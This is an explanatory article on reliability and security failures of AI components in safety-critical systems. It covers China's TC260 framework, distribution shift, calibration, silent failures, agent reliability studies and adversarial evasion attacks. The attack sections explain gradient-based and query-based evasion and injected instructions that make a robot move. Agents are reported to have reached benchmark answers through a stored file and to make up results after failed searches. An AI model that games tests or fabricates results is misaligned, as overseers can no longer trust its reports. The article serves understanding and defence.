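# Reliability and security failures as inherent safety risks in safety-critical AI

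## What do reliability, security and safety mean, and what is an inherent risk?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, serious injury, or severe damage to property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, car brakes, ventilators, reactor shutdown systems and power-grid controllers. Since the 2010s, engineers have been adding artificial intelligence to such systems, mostly machine learning. Machine learning software learns its behaviour from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A driverless car uses it to find pedestrians in camera images, and a hospital may use it to flag suspected tumours in scans.

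Engineers treat it as a reliability problem when these components make errors on their own, for instance because the weather or the patient differs from anything in the training data. They treat it as a security problem when someone deliberately causes an error, for instance by fixing a printed pattern to a road sign. Either can lead to an accident, and a framework from China's main AI standards body lists both among the "inherent safety risks" of AI. However, people use the word "inherent" in at least three senses, and evidence that settles whether a risk is inherent in one sense can be irrelevant in another.

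### The basic terms

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, adapts its vocabulary from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards. It defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. Safety risk is a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, so rare, catastrophic reactor meltdowns and frequent, moderate car crashes can be compared on one scale. Tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a given context, and a system is safe when its risk is below that level. The tolerable level can differ between passenger and military use of the same aircraft.

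In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) defines safety more strictly, as the absence of accidents, where an accident is an unplanned and unacceptable loss. Her definition keeps attention on losses, but the committee's is easier to apply before a system goes into use, because engineers can estimate a risk and compare it with a limit, while nobody can observe the absence of future accidents.

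A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. For example, a car that is heading for a crossing and has not detected a person on it is in a hazardous state, even if the person steps back in time.

Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. She points out that if a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, nobody would say the brakes failed, because no one designed them to stop a car in that distance. Makers of automated systems write such conditions down as an operational design domain, the places, weather, speeds or patients they designed the system for. Security is protection against people who deliberately try to make a system fail, misbehave or leak information.

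| | Car with automatic emergency braking | Radiation therapy machine | Chemical plant controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it is safety-critical | A missed obstacle can mean a dead pedestrian | An overdose can injure or kill the patient | A runaway reaction can kill workers and poison the area |
| Hazard | The car approaches a person whom its software has not detected | The beam is on and points at healthy tissue | Pressure in the vessel is above its limit |
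| Risk | Frequency of collisions, combined with their severity | Frequency of wrong doses, combined with the injury they do | Frequency of toxic releases, combined with the damage |
| Reliability | Probability that the brakes engage as specified through a year of driving in the stated weather | Probability that the machine delivers the prescribed dose through a course of treatment | Probability that the controller keeps temperature within limits between two overhauls |
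| Security | Protection against someone who hides an obstacle from the camera with a printed pattern | Protection against someone who alters the dose over the hospital network | Protection against someone who feeds in false sensor readings |
| Safety | The risk of collision is below the tolerable level | The risk of a harmful dose is below the tolerable level | The risk of a release is below the tolerable level |

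The fields of AI safety and AI security divide along similar lines. AI safety covers harm from AI systems whatever its cause, and the term is often used broadly to include harms unrelated to cars or hospitals. AI security deals with adversaries. A detector that misses a pedestrian in fog is a safety problem with no attacker. Stealing a model's parameters is a security problem, though it may injure nobody. A printed pattern that makes the detector miss the pedestrian is a problem for both fields.

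Reliability and security also differ in method. Reliability engineers usually treat component failures as random events that occur at a rate they can estimate from experience. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately. If a model errs on one input in a million, a capable attacker looks for that input and presents it every time. A low failure rate in ordinary traffic is therefore weak evidence of security, even though it is good evidence of reliability in that traffic.

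### From hazard analysis to maintenance

In conventional safety engineering, engineers first list the harms a system could cause, estimate the probability and severity of each, and compare the risk with the tolerable level. Where the risk is too high, they add safeguards and divide the required risk reduction among the subsystems. Each safety function gets a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. The National Academies committee gives traffic lights as a possible level 1 and the electronic flight controls of an aircraft as level 4. Higher levels require more redundancy, stricter design rules and more testing. Engineers then write requirements for every component, build it, and verify that it meets them. They validate that the assembled system does what its users need, hand it over, and maintain it. Textbooks draw this sequence as a V, with specification down one arm and testing up the other.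 In many industries the evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers call this work functional safety. Its general standard is IEC 61508, which ISO 26262 adapts to road vehicles.

A trained component disrupts the sequence at the requirements stage. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a pedestrian looks like, which is why developers use machine learning. They collect labelled examples and let an algorithm adjust the model's parameters until its errors on those examples are small. The examples then serve as a poor substitute for a specification. As the National Academies committee observes, many projects use data collected for another purpose, so it is unclear exactly what the data cover. A tester can measure how often the model is right on new examples but cannot trace a line of code back to a written requirement.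 The committee concludes that the established safeguards for ordinary software are not generally compatible with techniques that are "not specification driven". It also reports that, according to an international committee on AI standards, many current safety standards do not directly address machine learning and some forbid certain uses of it.

### Reliability is not safety

Leveson argues that safety and reliability are different properties, that neither implies the other, and that they sometimes conflict. She rejects the assumption, which underlies much of engineering, that a system will be safe if its parts do not fail.

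Leveson's main example of reliable parts in an unsafe system is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed on Mars in 1999. Its landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, which was normal and expected. The onboard software treated these signals as evidence that the craft had landed, as its requirements prescribed, and shut down the descent engines too early. The legs and software both worked as specified, but the designers had overlooked how they would interact. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. A whole system can also be reliable but unsafe. For example, a chemical plant may produce its chemicals very reliably while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood.

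A system can also be safe but unreliable. A fail-safe system moves to a harmless state when a part breaks, so it can be safe even if its parts break often. Human operators who depart from a prescribed procedure are unreliable by definition, yet Leveson notes that they have prevented accidents by doing so when the procedure did not fit the circumstances. Reliability and safety can even conflict. A stronger pressure tank, for example, bursts less often but may do more damage when it does.

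Reliability specialists accept most of this but dispute the emphasis. A practitioner with more than thirty years in the field, writing in the trade publication Reliamag, grants that a system can be reliable and unsafe, or safe and unreliable, but holds that reliable operation tends to be safer because operators have to react in a hurry to fewer sudden stops and deviations. The practitioner bases this on experience and gives no accident figures. The view is compatible with Leveson's argument that neither property implies the other, since the two can still be correlated.

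The standards have since incorporated part of the objection. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers road vehicles that operate as their makers intended but meet a situation beyond their capabilities. Such cases are common for a learned component. They also make it hard to say what counts as a failure. Leveson remarks that there can be no failure where nobody has specified or assumed any requirements, since any behaviour is then acceptable. If the only specification of a pedestrian detector is a set of pictures, it is unclear whether the detector has failed when it misses a person in a costume that no picture contained. Developers can settle the question only by stating requirements for the system around the model, such as that the car must not hit people within its operational design domain, whatever they are wearing.

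A reliability failure becomes a hazard when a wrong output changes what the whole system does and nothing corrects it in time to keep the system out of a state where somebody could get hurt. A vision model that mislabels a billboard makes an error but doesn't create a hazard. If the same model misses a cyclist, it creates a hazard when the braking software relies on vision alone, but not when radar triggers the brakes anyway. In a hospital, a missed tumour is more dangerous when the software decides which scans a radiologist will see than when the radiologist reads every scan. In a chemical plant, the danger from a controller error depends largely on whether a mechanical relief valve opens regardless of what the controller does.

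Suppose a camera and its backup radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person once in a million encounters. If both tend to miss the same people, such as those walking in heavy rain, the joint rate can be close to one in 1,000, and the radar adds almost nothing. Engineers call failures that share a cause in this way common-cause failures. The risk of the whole system depends on how often parts fail together as well as how often each part fails.

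### What the Chinese framework calls inherent

The phrase "inherent safety risks" is best known from TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). TC260 is a Chinese technical committee for cybersecurity standards under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The framework is not binding. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare it to the voluntary risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster.

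Version 1.0 divides risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from models and algorithms, data, and the AI systems themselves. Application risks arise when people use AI, and range from leaked secrets and cyberattacks to propaganda and help with weapons. The models and algorithms category has six entries: explainability, bias, robustness, stealing and tampering, unreliable output, and adversarial attack.

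Three of the six directly concern reliability and security, though they do not match the engineers' terms. The entry on robustness covers both "complex and changing operational environments" and malicious interference, so it combines a reliability problem with a security problem. Unreliable output is narrower than unreliability in Leveson's sense and refers to generative AI that presents invented content as fact. The entry on adversarial attack covers inputs crafted to mislead a model. The term has a broader sense, which is any deliberate manipulation of a model's inputs, training data or parameters that makes it err, and the framework covers the rest of that meaning in its entries on tampering and poisoned training data.

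Some of the blurring between safety and security comes from language. The Chinese word *anquan* means both. In *China* (2024), the legal news service DataGuidance gave the title of the same document with "safety" in the headline and "security" in the body.

The framework also separates a flaw from the harm it causes. Version 1.0 lists self-driving and medical diagnosis under application risks and warns that erroneous decisions, degraded performance and loss of control can threaten users' personal safety. A detector's weakness in fog is thus an inherent risk, and a resulting collision is an application risk. For a safety engineer, both are on one causal path, and an analysis that considered each class separately would miss the brakes, the second sensor and the driver, which affect whether the weakness leads to a collision.

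Version 2.0, published in September 2025, kept both classes and added a third, derivative risks, for AI's wider effects on jobs, energy use, education and ethics, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from the European standardisation office in China. Version 2.0 also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on the application, the level of intelligence and the scale of use. The grading brings the framework closer to the engineers' notion of risk, because the same model can receive different grades in a shopping app and a hospital. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme still rather high-level and note that it leaves the details to each sector's regulators. They also note that the new version covers defects in openly released models more fully. These defects can spread to every product built on those models. The safety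 guidelines, which in version 1.0 set out duties for developers, providers and users, now follow the stages of a system's life.

A third version followed on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that it updates the classification of risks and still works by classifying risks and then matching them with technical and administrative measures. A commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, adds that version 3.0 gives autonomous software agents and robots separate entries among the application risks. The vocabulary also appears in diplomacy. A day after the release, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that Beijing takes the technology's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, as paraphrased in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

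### Three senses of "inherent"

The framework's classification lists concerns but gives no failure rates or test results, so it cannot show how large any of these risks is or whether anyone can remove it. Evidence about a risk's size has to be judged separately from evidence about whether it can be removed.

Under the framework, a risk is inherent if it arises from the technology and not from misuse. For example, a pedestrian detector may fail in fog while the car's owner drives as the manual prescribes. Adversarial attacks also count, even though they require someone with bad intentions, because the owner is not misusing the car and the attacker exploits a weakness that was already in the model. By contrast, a criminal who uses a working language model to write fraudulent emails is misusing it. To establish an inherent risk in this sense, it is enough to show that the weakness exists in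 a system in its intended use. The framework does not apply this definition consistently, because it also lists foreign export restrictions on chips and software as an inherent risk, and those are a matter of trade policy.

A stronger claim is that nobody can remove the weakness from the component. An ordinary programming error also arises from the technology, but a programmer can correct it, and this may not be true of errors in machine learning. The National Academies committee calls machine learning "inherently statistical". Training rarely eliminates all errors on the training examples, and even a model that makes none there may fail on new inputs. Mathematical bounds on the error exist, but their assumptions do not hold in practice. The committee compares a 5 percent error rate, which it calls excellent on a well-known image-recognition test, with failure rates below one in a billion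 for critical subsystems. It judges the gap essentially impossible to close "through statistical learning alone". The comparison shows the scale of the problem, but the first rate counts wrong labels on single pictures and the second counts subsystem failures. A car sees the same pedestrian in many successive frames, so one wrong label does not necessarily make the subsystem fail. The committee is more cautious about attacks, saying that successful defence remains difficult. That difficulty is some evidence that the weakness cannot be removed, but it is not proof, and better training methods could overcome it.

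The third claim is that a risk is inherent if it remains in the whole system after all the safeguards are in place. Taken literally, this is true of every system. Even commercial jet aviation had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022, which the National Academies committee translates into one flight a day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. The claim is informative when the remaining risk is above the tolerable level. Evidence about a component cannot establish that, because a system can be safe despite a fallible part, and the Mars Polar Lander showed that a system can be unsafe even when none of its parts is faulty.

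People have long disagreed about whether some systems are beyond rescue in this way. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems with two features. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, which means that a disturbance in one part spreads rapidly to the rest. He argued that added safeguards make matters worse because they add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that societies should not build such systems where an accident would be catastrophic.

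In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept Perrow's diagnosis and his point about redundancy but call his conclusion too pessimistic. They argue that redundancy is only one way to make a system safer, and among the least effective. Designers can also replace dangerous materials, simplify the design, or loosen the coupling, as air traffic control does by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft well apart. They can limit the damage without foreseeing every cause, as lifeboats do when a ship sinks. Dulac and colleagues are engineers with a rival method to promote, and they rely on cases and argument without counting accidents before and after such changes. Their reply does show that the inevitability Perrow describes depends on design choices. For a system with an AI component, those choices include how much authority the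 component gets and how much margin the rest of the system keeps for its errors. As Dulac and colleagues say, engineers can inform but not settle the question of how much risk is acceptable in return for the system's benefits.

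## How does an AI component fail when nobody attacks it?

How much margin a system needs depends on how its AI component fails. In practice, errors cluster in particular weather, places or patients, and they often come without warning. A second look a moment later would correct nearly all errors if they occurred at random, but it is less effective when they cluster.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The National Academies committee names three causes: training data that don't cover the whole operational design domain, training in simulation, and rare cases that become common.

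Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, measured the effect of a gap in training data. They trained five object detectors on 12,424 pictures of clear daytime traffic and tested them on about 3,100 pictures of fog, rain, snow and night. Mean average precision, which combines how many of the objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are real, fell by up to 62.9 percent at night. The least robust detector kept an average of 69 percent of its clear daytime score across the four conditions. However, the clear daytime pictures come from a different collection than the others, so part of the drop may reflect differences in cameras, streets or labelling. The night pictures also contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks.

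Small samples are common in this field. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions a set of 101 real fog images, and adds that researchers usually report average precision rather than the result at the confidence threshold a car would use. That threshold matters because a car that ignores detections below 0.5 will miss a real pedestrian if fog lowers the detector's confidence from 0.7 to 0.4. A lower threshold would keep the pedestrian but cause more false alarms.

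Developers train in simulation because real data on rare, dangerous situations are hard to collect. Simulated pictures never match real ones exactly, and experiments with robots show that even a small mismatch can make a model fail. These robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera pictures and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) reports that one such model, π0, completed about 65 percent of its tasks from the camera position used in training and 6.3 percent after the camera was turned by 15 degrees. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing one condition at a time. π0's success rate fell from 94.2 percent to 15.8 percent when the camera view changed, and to 6.6 percent when the arm started from a different position. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped because the change in the main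 camera's view did not affect it. After that change, one model succeeded in 59.7 percent of its tasks with the wrist camera and 16.8 percent without it.

Both studies tested the robots in simulators, so they do not measure how performance changes in the real world. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that a physical robot succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts at a task with headphones and a stand, seen from a camera position absent from training. With a different training method, it succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts at this task and in all 30 at an easier task with a laptop lid. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) attributes most of the brittleness to how the models represent space and argues that they have untapped robustness. If so, developers may be able to fix much of this weakness.

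Shift can also occur when the training data included every kind of case and only the proportions change. Training minimises the average error, so it sacrifices accuracy on rare cases to improve accuracy on common ones. Suppose a model misreads scans from 2 percent of patients in a common group and 20 percent in a rare group. In a university hospital where the rare group makes up 5 percent of patients, the overall error rate is 2.9 percent. In a veterans' hospital where it makes up 40 percent, the overall error rate is 9.2 percent. Consistent with this explanation, Mahin and colleagues found that buses, which made up under 2 percent of the labelled objects in training, were the category most sensitive to the weather. The shape or size of buses could also explain that sensitivity.

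### Spurious correlations and novel objects

A model can also give correct answers by relying on a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. The National Academies committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background to identify bears. Such a system does well in an ordinary test because the test pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures and also show bears in snow.

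The robots that Fei and colleagues tested had apparently learned which movement belongs to which scene. Rewording the instructions hurt the robots less than most other changes did, and when the researchers gave one model no instruction at all, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they changed the goal within the same scene, for instance from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, success dropped almost to zero, and the robots tended to go for the original object. *ProGAL-VLA* (2026), which proposes a rival design, reports that an older model handled a plausible but wrong object 41.2 percent of the time. In a factory, a robot is a hazard if it carries out its familiar movement after a worker has told it to do something else.

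Other errors arise inside the operational design domain because new things keep appearing there. The National Academies committee calls such environments open worlds and gives novel vehicles and novel diseases as examples of what can appear in them. The detectors that Mahin and colleagues trained have four categories: car, bus, truck and person. They can only give an unfamiliar object one of these labels or treat it as background. If a detector treats an overturned trailer as background, the path-planning software receives data showing an empty road.

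*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven robot models on a mild version of the problem. Adding an extra object to the scene reduced the robots' successes by 22 percent on average. The robots only had to ignore the object, whereas a self-driving car has to detect such an object and assess whether it might move. Engineers can add a separate novelty detector, but it also makes errors.

### Poor calibration and silent failure

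A wrong output does less harm if the component signals that it is unsure. Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of 100 detections with 90 percent confidence, about 90 should be real. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the outputs into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

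Here n_b is the number of outputs in group b and N is the total number. A low average can hide a group with a large gap. If 80 outputs have 90 percent confidence and 72 of them are right, their gap is zero. If another 20 have 60 percent confidence and 6 are right, their gap is 30 points, but the overall error is only 0.06.

Mahin and colleagues found that detectors of the YOLO family, a fast and widely used design, were better calibrated than the other two designs they tested. However, the calibration measure covers only the detections a model makes. This is a limitation for cars, because a pedestrian the detector misses has no confidence score and is left out of the calculation.

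A silent failure is a wrong output that comes with no error signal, and often with high stated confidence. A conventional program typically stops with an error message if it tries to divide by zero, but a neural network given an image full of glare returns a list of objects as usual. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) ran a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator and required it to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames. It was 99 percent reliable in 100 ordinary scenarios. In 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, it broke the rule 31 times without any internal sign that its perception had degraded. Yang and Wang designed these scenarios to provoke errors, so 31 percent is not a rate to expect on the road, and breaking the rule does not necessarily mean hitting a pedestrian.

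### Faulty hardware and lost services

Even a well-trained model can give wrong answers if the chip it runs on miscalculates. Cosmic rays, temperature, voltage fluctuations and ageing can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back, according to *In-Situ Hardware Error Detection Using Specification-Derived Petri Net Models* (2025). The effect depends on which bit flips. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of the number 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. An attacker can also cause such flips.

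Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a paper on computing with encrypted data, lists subtle manufacturing defects and design bugs among its causes. The paper cites reports from Meta, Google and Alibaba that processors and AI accelerators still produce such errors in production despite extensive validation. Error-correcting codes protect memory well, but they do not detect when a processor adds two correct numbers incorrectly.

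*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes an experiment that injected faults into the simulated logic gates of a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models. The experiment took over three million simulator hours. Some faults turned results into zero, infinity or an invalid number. When bits flipped, it was usually more than one at a time, and the errors formed regular patterns in the output. Flipping single bits at random is therefore an unrepresentative test of a model's tolerance. Because the researchers injected the faults themselves, the experiment shows what the corruption looks like but not how often it occurs in a car or a ventilator.

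An AI component may also depend on services outside its own computer, such as a map server, satellite positioning or a hospital database. Losing one is usually easier to notice than a bit flip, because a request times out or returns an error, but the software may then handle the loss in a dangerous way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks with software tools, might treat a failed search as proof that there is nothing to find, or make up results.

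They tested this on 15 agents by injecting faults into 20 percent of calls, most often timeouts and server errors. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the results page of the study, the agents kept between 81 and 100 percent of their normal accuracy. However, most of the faults were temporary. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries each faulty call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30, 50 and 70 percent, so only about 2 percent of calls fail for good. The results are therefore little evidence of how the agents would handle an outage that lasts an hour.

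### One error on its way from the camera to the brakes

In the typical driverless car that the National Academies committee describes, several vision components pass their detections to software that combines them with data from other sensors and locates the car. A planner then chooses a path, and a controller turns it into steering and braking. Between detection and planning, a tracker links detections of the same object from frame to frame and estimates where it is heading.

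Yang and Wang's simulations contain three errors that would propagate differently through such a car. The simulations recorded only the detector's output, and what happens after that depends on how a manufacturer designs the car.

In one scenario, a mailbox hid up to 40 percent of a pedestrian, and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. If the car's detection threshold is 0.5, the detector still reports the pedestrian. If it is 0.8, the detector misses the pedestrian for those three frames, but a tracker normally carries an object forward at its last known speed for a short while, so the planner still receives a position for the pedestrian. This works unless the pedestrian turns towards the road during the gap.

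In another scenario, the car turns a corner into a low sun, and glare blinds the camera for about 1.5 seconds. The detector misses a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. A tracker that drops objects after five missed frames deletes the pedestrian, the planner draws a path through the apparently empty space, and the controller correctly follows it. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels 21 metres during the 1.5 seconds of glare. Radar could stop the error because glare does not affect it. A tracker that remembers objects for longer could too, but it would also make the car brake for people who have already left.

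In the third error, the detector sees a pedestrian but labels the person with high confidence as another object, such as a statue. The tracker receives a steady signal, and radar confirms that something is there. The planner may then leave as little room as it would for a lamp post, so the car passes close by at full speed. This causes no harm as long as the person stands still. To tolerate this error, the planner has to keep the car at a distance from anything the size of a person, whatever the label.

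Errors can also enter after perception. In *LIBERO-MOR*, the robots kept on average 33 percent of their normal successes when something blocked a camera's view, 39 percent when the measured position of the gripper was noisy, and 48 percent when their movements started late, which perfect detection would not have prevented.

### Why average accuracy is a poor guide to safety

The glare caused damage because the missed frames were consecutive. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1 percent of frames, and the car needs only one detection in ten frames to brake in time. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing all ten frames is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is negligible.

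Now suppose that the detector never sees 0.5 percent of pedestrians, perhaps because of their clothing or posture. These people account for half of all misses. The other half is scattered at random over everybody else, at about 0.5 percent of frames, so the average is still 1 percent. For most pedestrians, the probability of ten misses in a row is even lower than before, about 10⁻²³. For those whom the detector never sees, it is 1. Together this gives

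0.995 × 10⁻²³ + 0.005 × 1 ≈ 0.005,

or about 1 in 200. Both detectors are right in 99 percent of frames, yet the second is more dangerous by a factor of more than 10¹⁷.

For the same reason, better accuracy can leave the risk unchanged. If the developers removed every random miss from the second detector, they would halve its error rate, but the risk would still be 1 in 200. A detector that misses 2 percent of frames at random would score worse on a benchmark, but its chance of ten misses in a row would be about 10⁻¹⁷. In general, if q is the share of frames in which the detector misses a given pedestrian, the risk is the average of q¹⁰ over all pedestrians. With an average miss rate of 1 percent, the risk can be anywhere from 10⁻²⁰ to 1 in 100.

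The numbers are invented, and real detectors fall somewhere between the two cases. Successive frames look similar, so whatever hides a person in one frame will probably hide the same person in the next. Developers can therefore learn little about safety from average accuracy unless they also know whom the detector misses and for how long.

### Language models and agents

A hospital may use a language model to summarise patient records. The model produces text that is likely given its training and input, so an invented fact can read as fluently as a true one. A summary that lists no allergies for a patient allergic to penicillin can look just like a correct summary.

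Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that plausible errors of this kind may be more dangerous than obvious ones, because few organisations adopt a system that looks broken. They use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is justified. Every correct summary makes a doctor less inclined to open the record, and severe errors may be too rare to restore the doctor's caution. Linking the model to source documents reduces invention but can make misplaced confidence worse, since a genuine document can make a claim look credible even when it does not support it. If the model can also act through software tools, a small misreading can change an order instead of only producing a wrong sentence. The paper is a perspective piece without measurements of its own, but it cites experiments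 in which users often accepted incorrect recommendations and explanations did not reliably help them judge when to trust the system.

Rabanser and colleagues provide measurements, though not from hospitals or factories. They tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, a collection of research questions that require web browsing and work with files. The second came from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and pay refunds. They used the 26 τ-bench tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. They computed twelve metrics in four groups.

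| | What Rabanser and colleagues did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran every task five times | Low for all models; agents chose similar actions but in varying order |
| Robustness | Reworded each task five ways, injected faults and changed data formats | Most agents coped with faults and new formats; sensitivity to rewording varied widely |
| Predictability | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was | Calibration improved in newer models; the ability to tell successes from failures improved only on τ-bench |
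| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and grade their severity | Fewer violations in newer models; wrong charges and refunds remained the most common |

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability, an average of the first three groups, rose only a little. On GAIA, reliability barely changed, and according to the results page, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable there than their predecessors.

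For each task, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes in five runs score 0.36, and three score 0.04. GPT-5.5 completed 79.5 percent of the airline tasks and scored 0.829 for outcome consistency, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. That score would result if, in about seven of the 26 tasks, one run in five ended differently from the other four. Its discrimination score was 0.72, which means that in a random pair of one success and one failure, its confidence was higher for the success 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A supervisor who checked only the cases where its confidence was low would miss many of its errors.

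Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability must be measured separately from accuracy, because accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is perfect, and current agents are far from that. Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* supports this: an agent with 74.7 percent accuracy scored 0.64 for outcome consistency, while one with 20 percent accuracy scored 0.72. The weaker agent's score also shows why consistency alone is not enough, since an agent can score well by failing at the same tasks every time.

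The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and used a language model to judge safety violations. The researchers found that agents could access the GAIA answers through a stored file and online copies, and they blocked this access before the final version. The benchmark tasks, such as handling refunds and searching the web, differ greatly from choosing drug doses, so the scores can't be used to estimate error rates in a clinic. The finding most likely to apply in safety-critical settings is that accuracy can improve without a matching improvement in reliability.

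Rabanser and colleagues prefer an agent that always fails at the same tasks to one that fails unpredictably, because developers can identify those tasks and add safeguards. In the pedestrian example, the fatal misses were the predictable ones. The two cases differ in whether anyone knows about the weakness beforehand. If a hospital ran an agent five times on the same record and compared the answers, it would notice an error that appeared in one run, but not a misreading that appeared in all five.

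## How can an attacker turn the same weaknesses into an accident?

How easily an attacker can find and exploit a model's weaknesses depends on the attacker's access to the system. Security engineers therefore start from a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the taxonomy of attacks that NIST uses. It separates attacks during training from attacks on a finished model. An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it produce wrong outputs, extract secrets from it or, with generative AI, get around its restrictions. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters and training data, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. The taxonomy leaves out conventional cyberattacks on the computers around a model, although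 these could cause the same accidents.

Safety engineers may find it more practical to sort attacks by the part of the system the attacker touches, because each part needs its own protection.

| What the attacker touches | Closest capability in the NIST taxonomy | Possible accident |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Control of test data | A car takes a stop sign for a speed limit sign and drives into a crossing |
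| Sensors | Control of test data | A drone follows a false satellite position into a power line |
| Training data | Control of training data | A chemical plant's alarm software learns to treat a dangerous pressure pattern as normal |
| Stored parameters | Control of the model | Software that sorts hospital scans starts to give meaningless results |
| Instructions | Query access, or control of documents the model reads | A robot obeys a hidden command and moves while a worker is within reach |
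| Supply chain | Control of the model or its source code | Every vehicle built on a tampered model overlooks the same object |

### Inputs

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to make a trained model produce a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change is often too small for a person to notice. A simple linear model shows how a change this small can have a large effect.

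Suppose a model multiplies every pixel value in a picture by a weight, adds up the results, and reports a pedestrian if the total score is above zero. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, since each pixel has one value for red, one for green and one for blue. Let the values run from 0 to 1, and let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker changes each value by 2/255, which is two steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. To lower the score, the attacker reduces the values that have positive weights and raises those that have negative weights. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total shift is

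150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 11.8.

A pedestrian with a score of 5 would drop to −6.8, and the model would miss the person.

If the changes have the same size but random directions, most of them cancel out. The typical shift is then

√150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.03.

The pedestrian's score would stay close to 5. The attack is about 388 times as strong as random noise of the same size. That ratio is the square root of the number of values in the picture, so it grows as pictures get larger.

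This is why tests with random noise do not find adversarial errors. The probability that a random pattern shifts the score by at least a tenth as much as the attack does is below 10⁻³²⁶, so a tester would almost certainly never find such a pattern by chance.

Deep neural networks are nonlinear, but they often respond almost linearly to very small changes in their input. A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient to find whether raising each pixel's value would raise or lower the score. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in the worst direction. Stronger methods take many small steps and recalculate the gradient each time. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation for adversarial examples, that models rely on image features that do not match human perception. The two explanations are compatible because a model can give weight to many faint patterns that people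 ignore.

Keeping the model secret offers limited protection. A black-box attacker can repeatedly change an input and observe how the output changes, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also train a substitute model and use adversarial examples built for it against the target, because different models often make the same mistakes. Stealing a model's parameters can still create a safety problem, because it gives a black-box attacker white-box access.

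An attacker who cannot edit a car's camera images directly has to change the scene in front of the camera. The change must work at different distances and angles and in different light. Researchers have misled face recognition with printed glasses frames and a road sign classifier with black and white stickers. Object detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because they examine many regions of a picture at different scales. If the car also tracks objects from frame to frame, the attack has to work for enough consecutive frames that the tracker drops the object. These results do not establish how well such attacks work on cars that people can buy.

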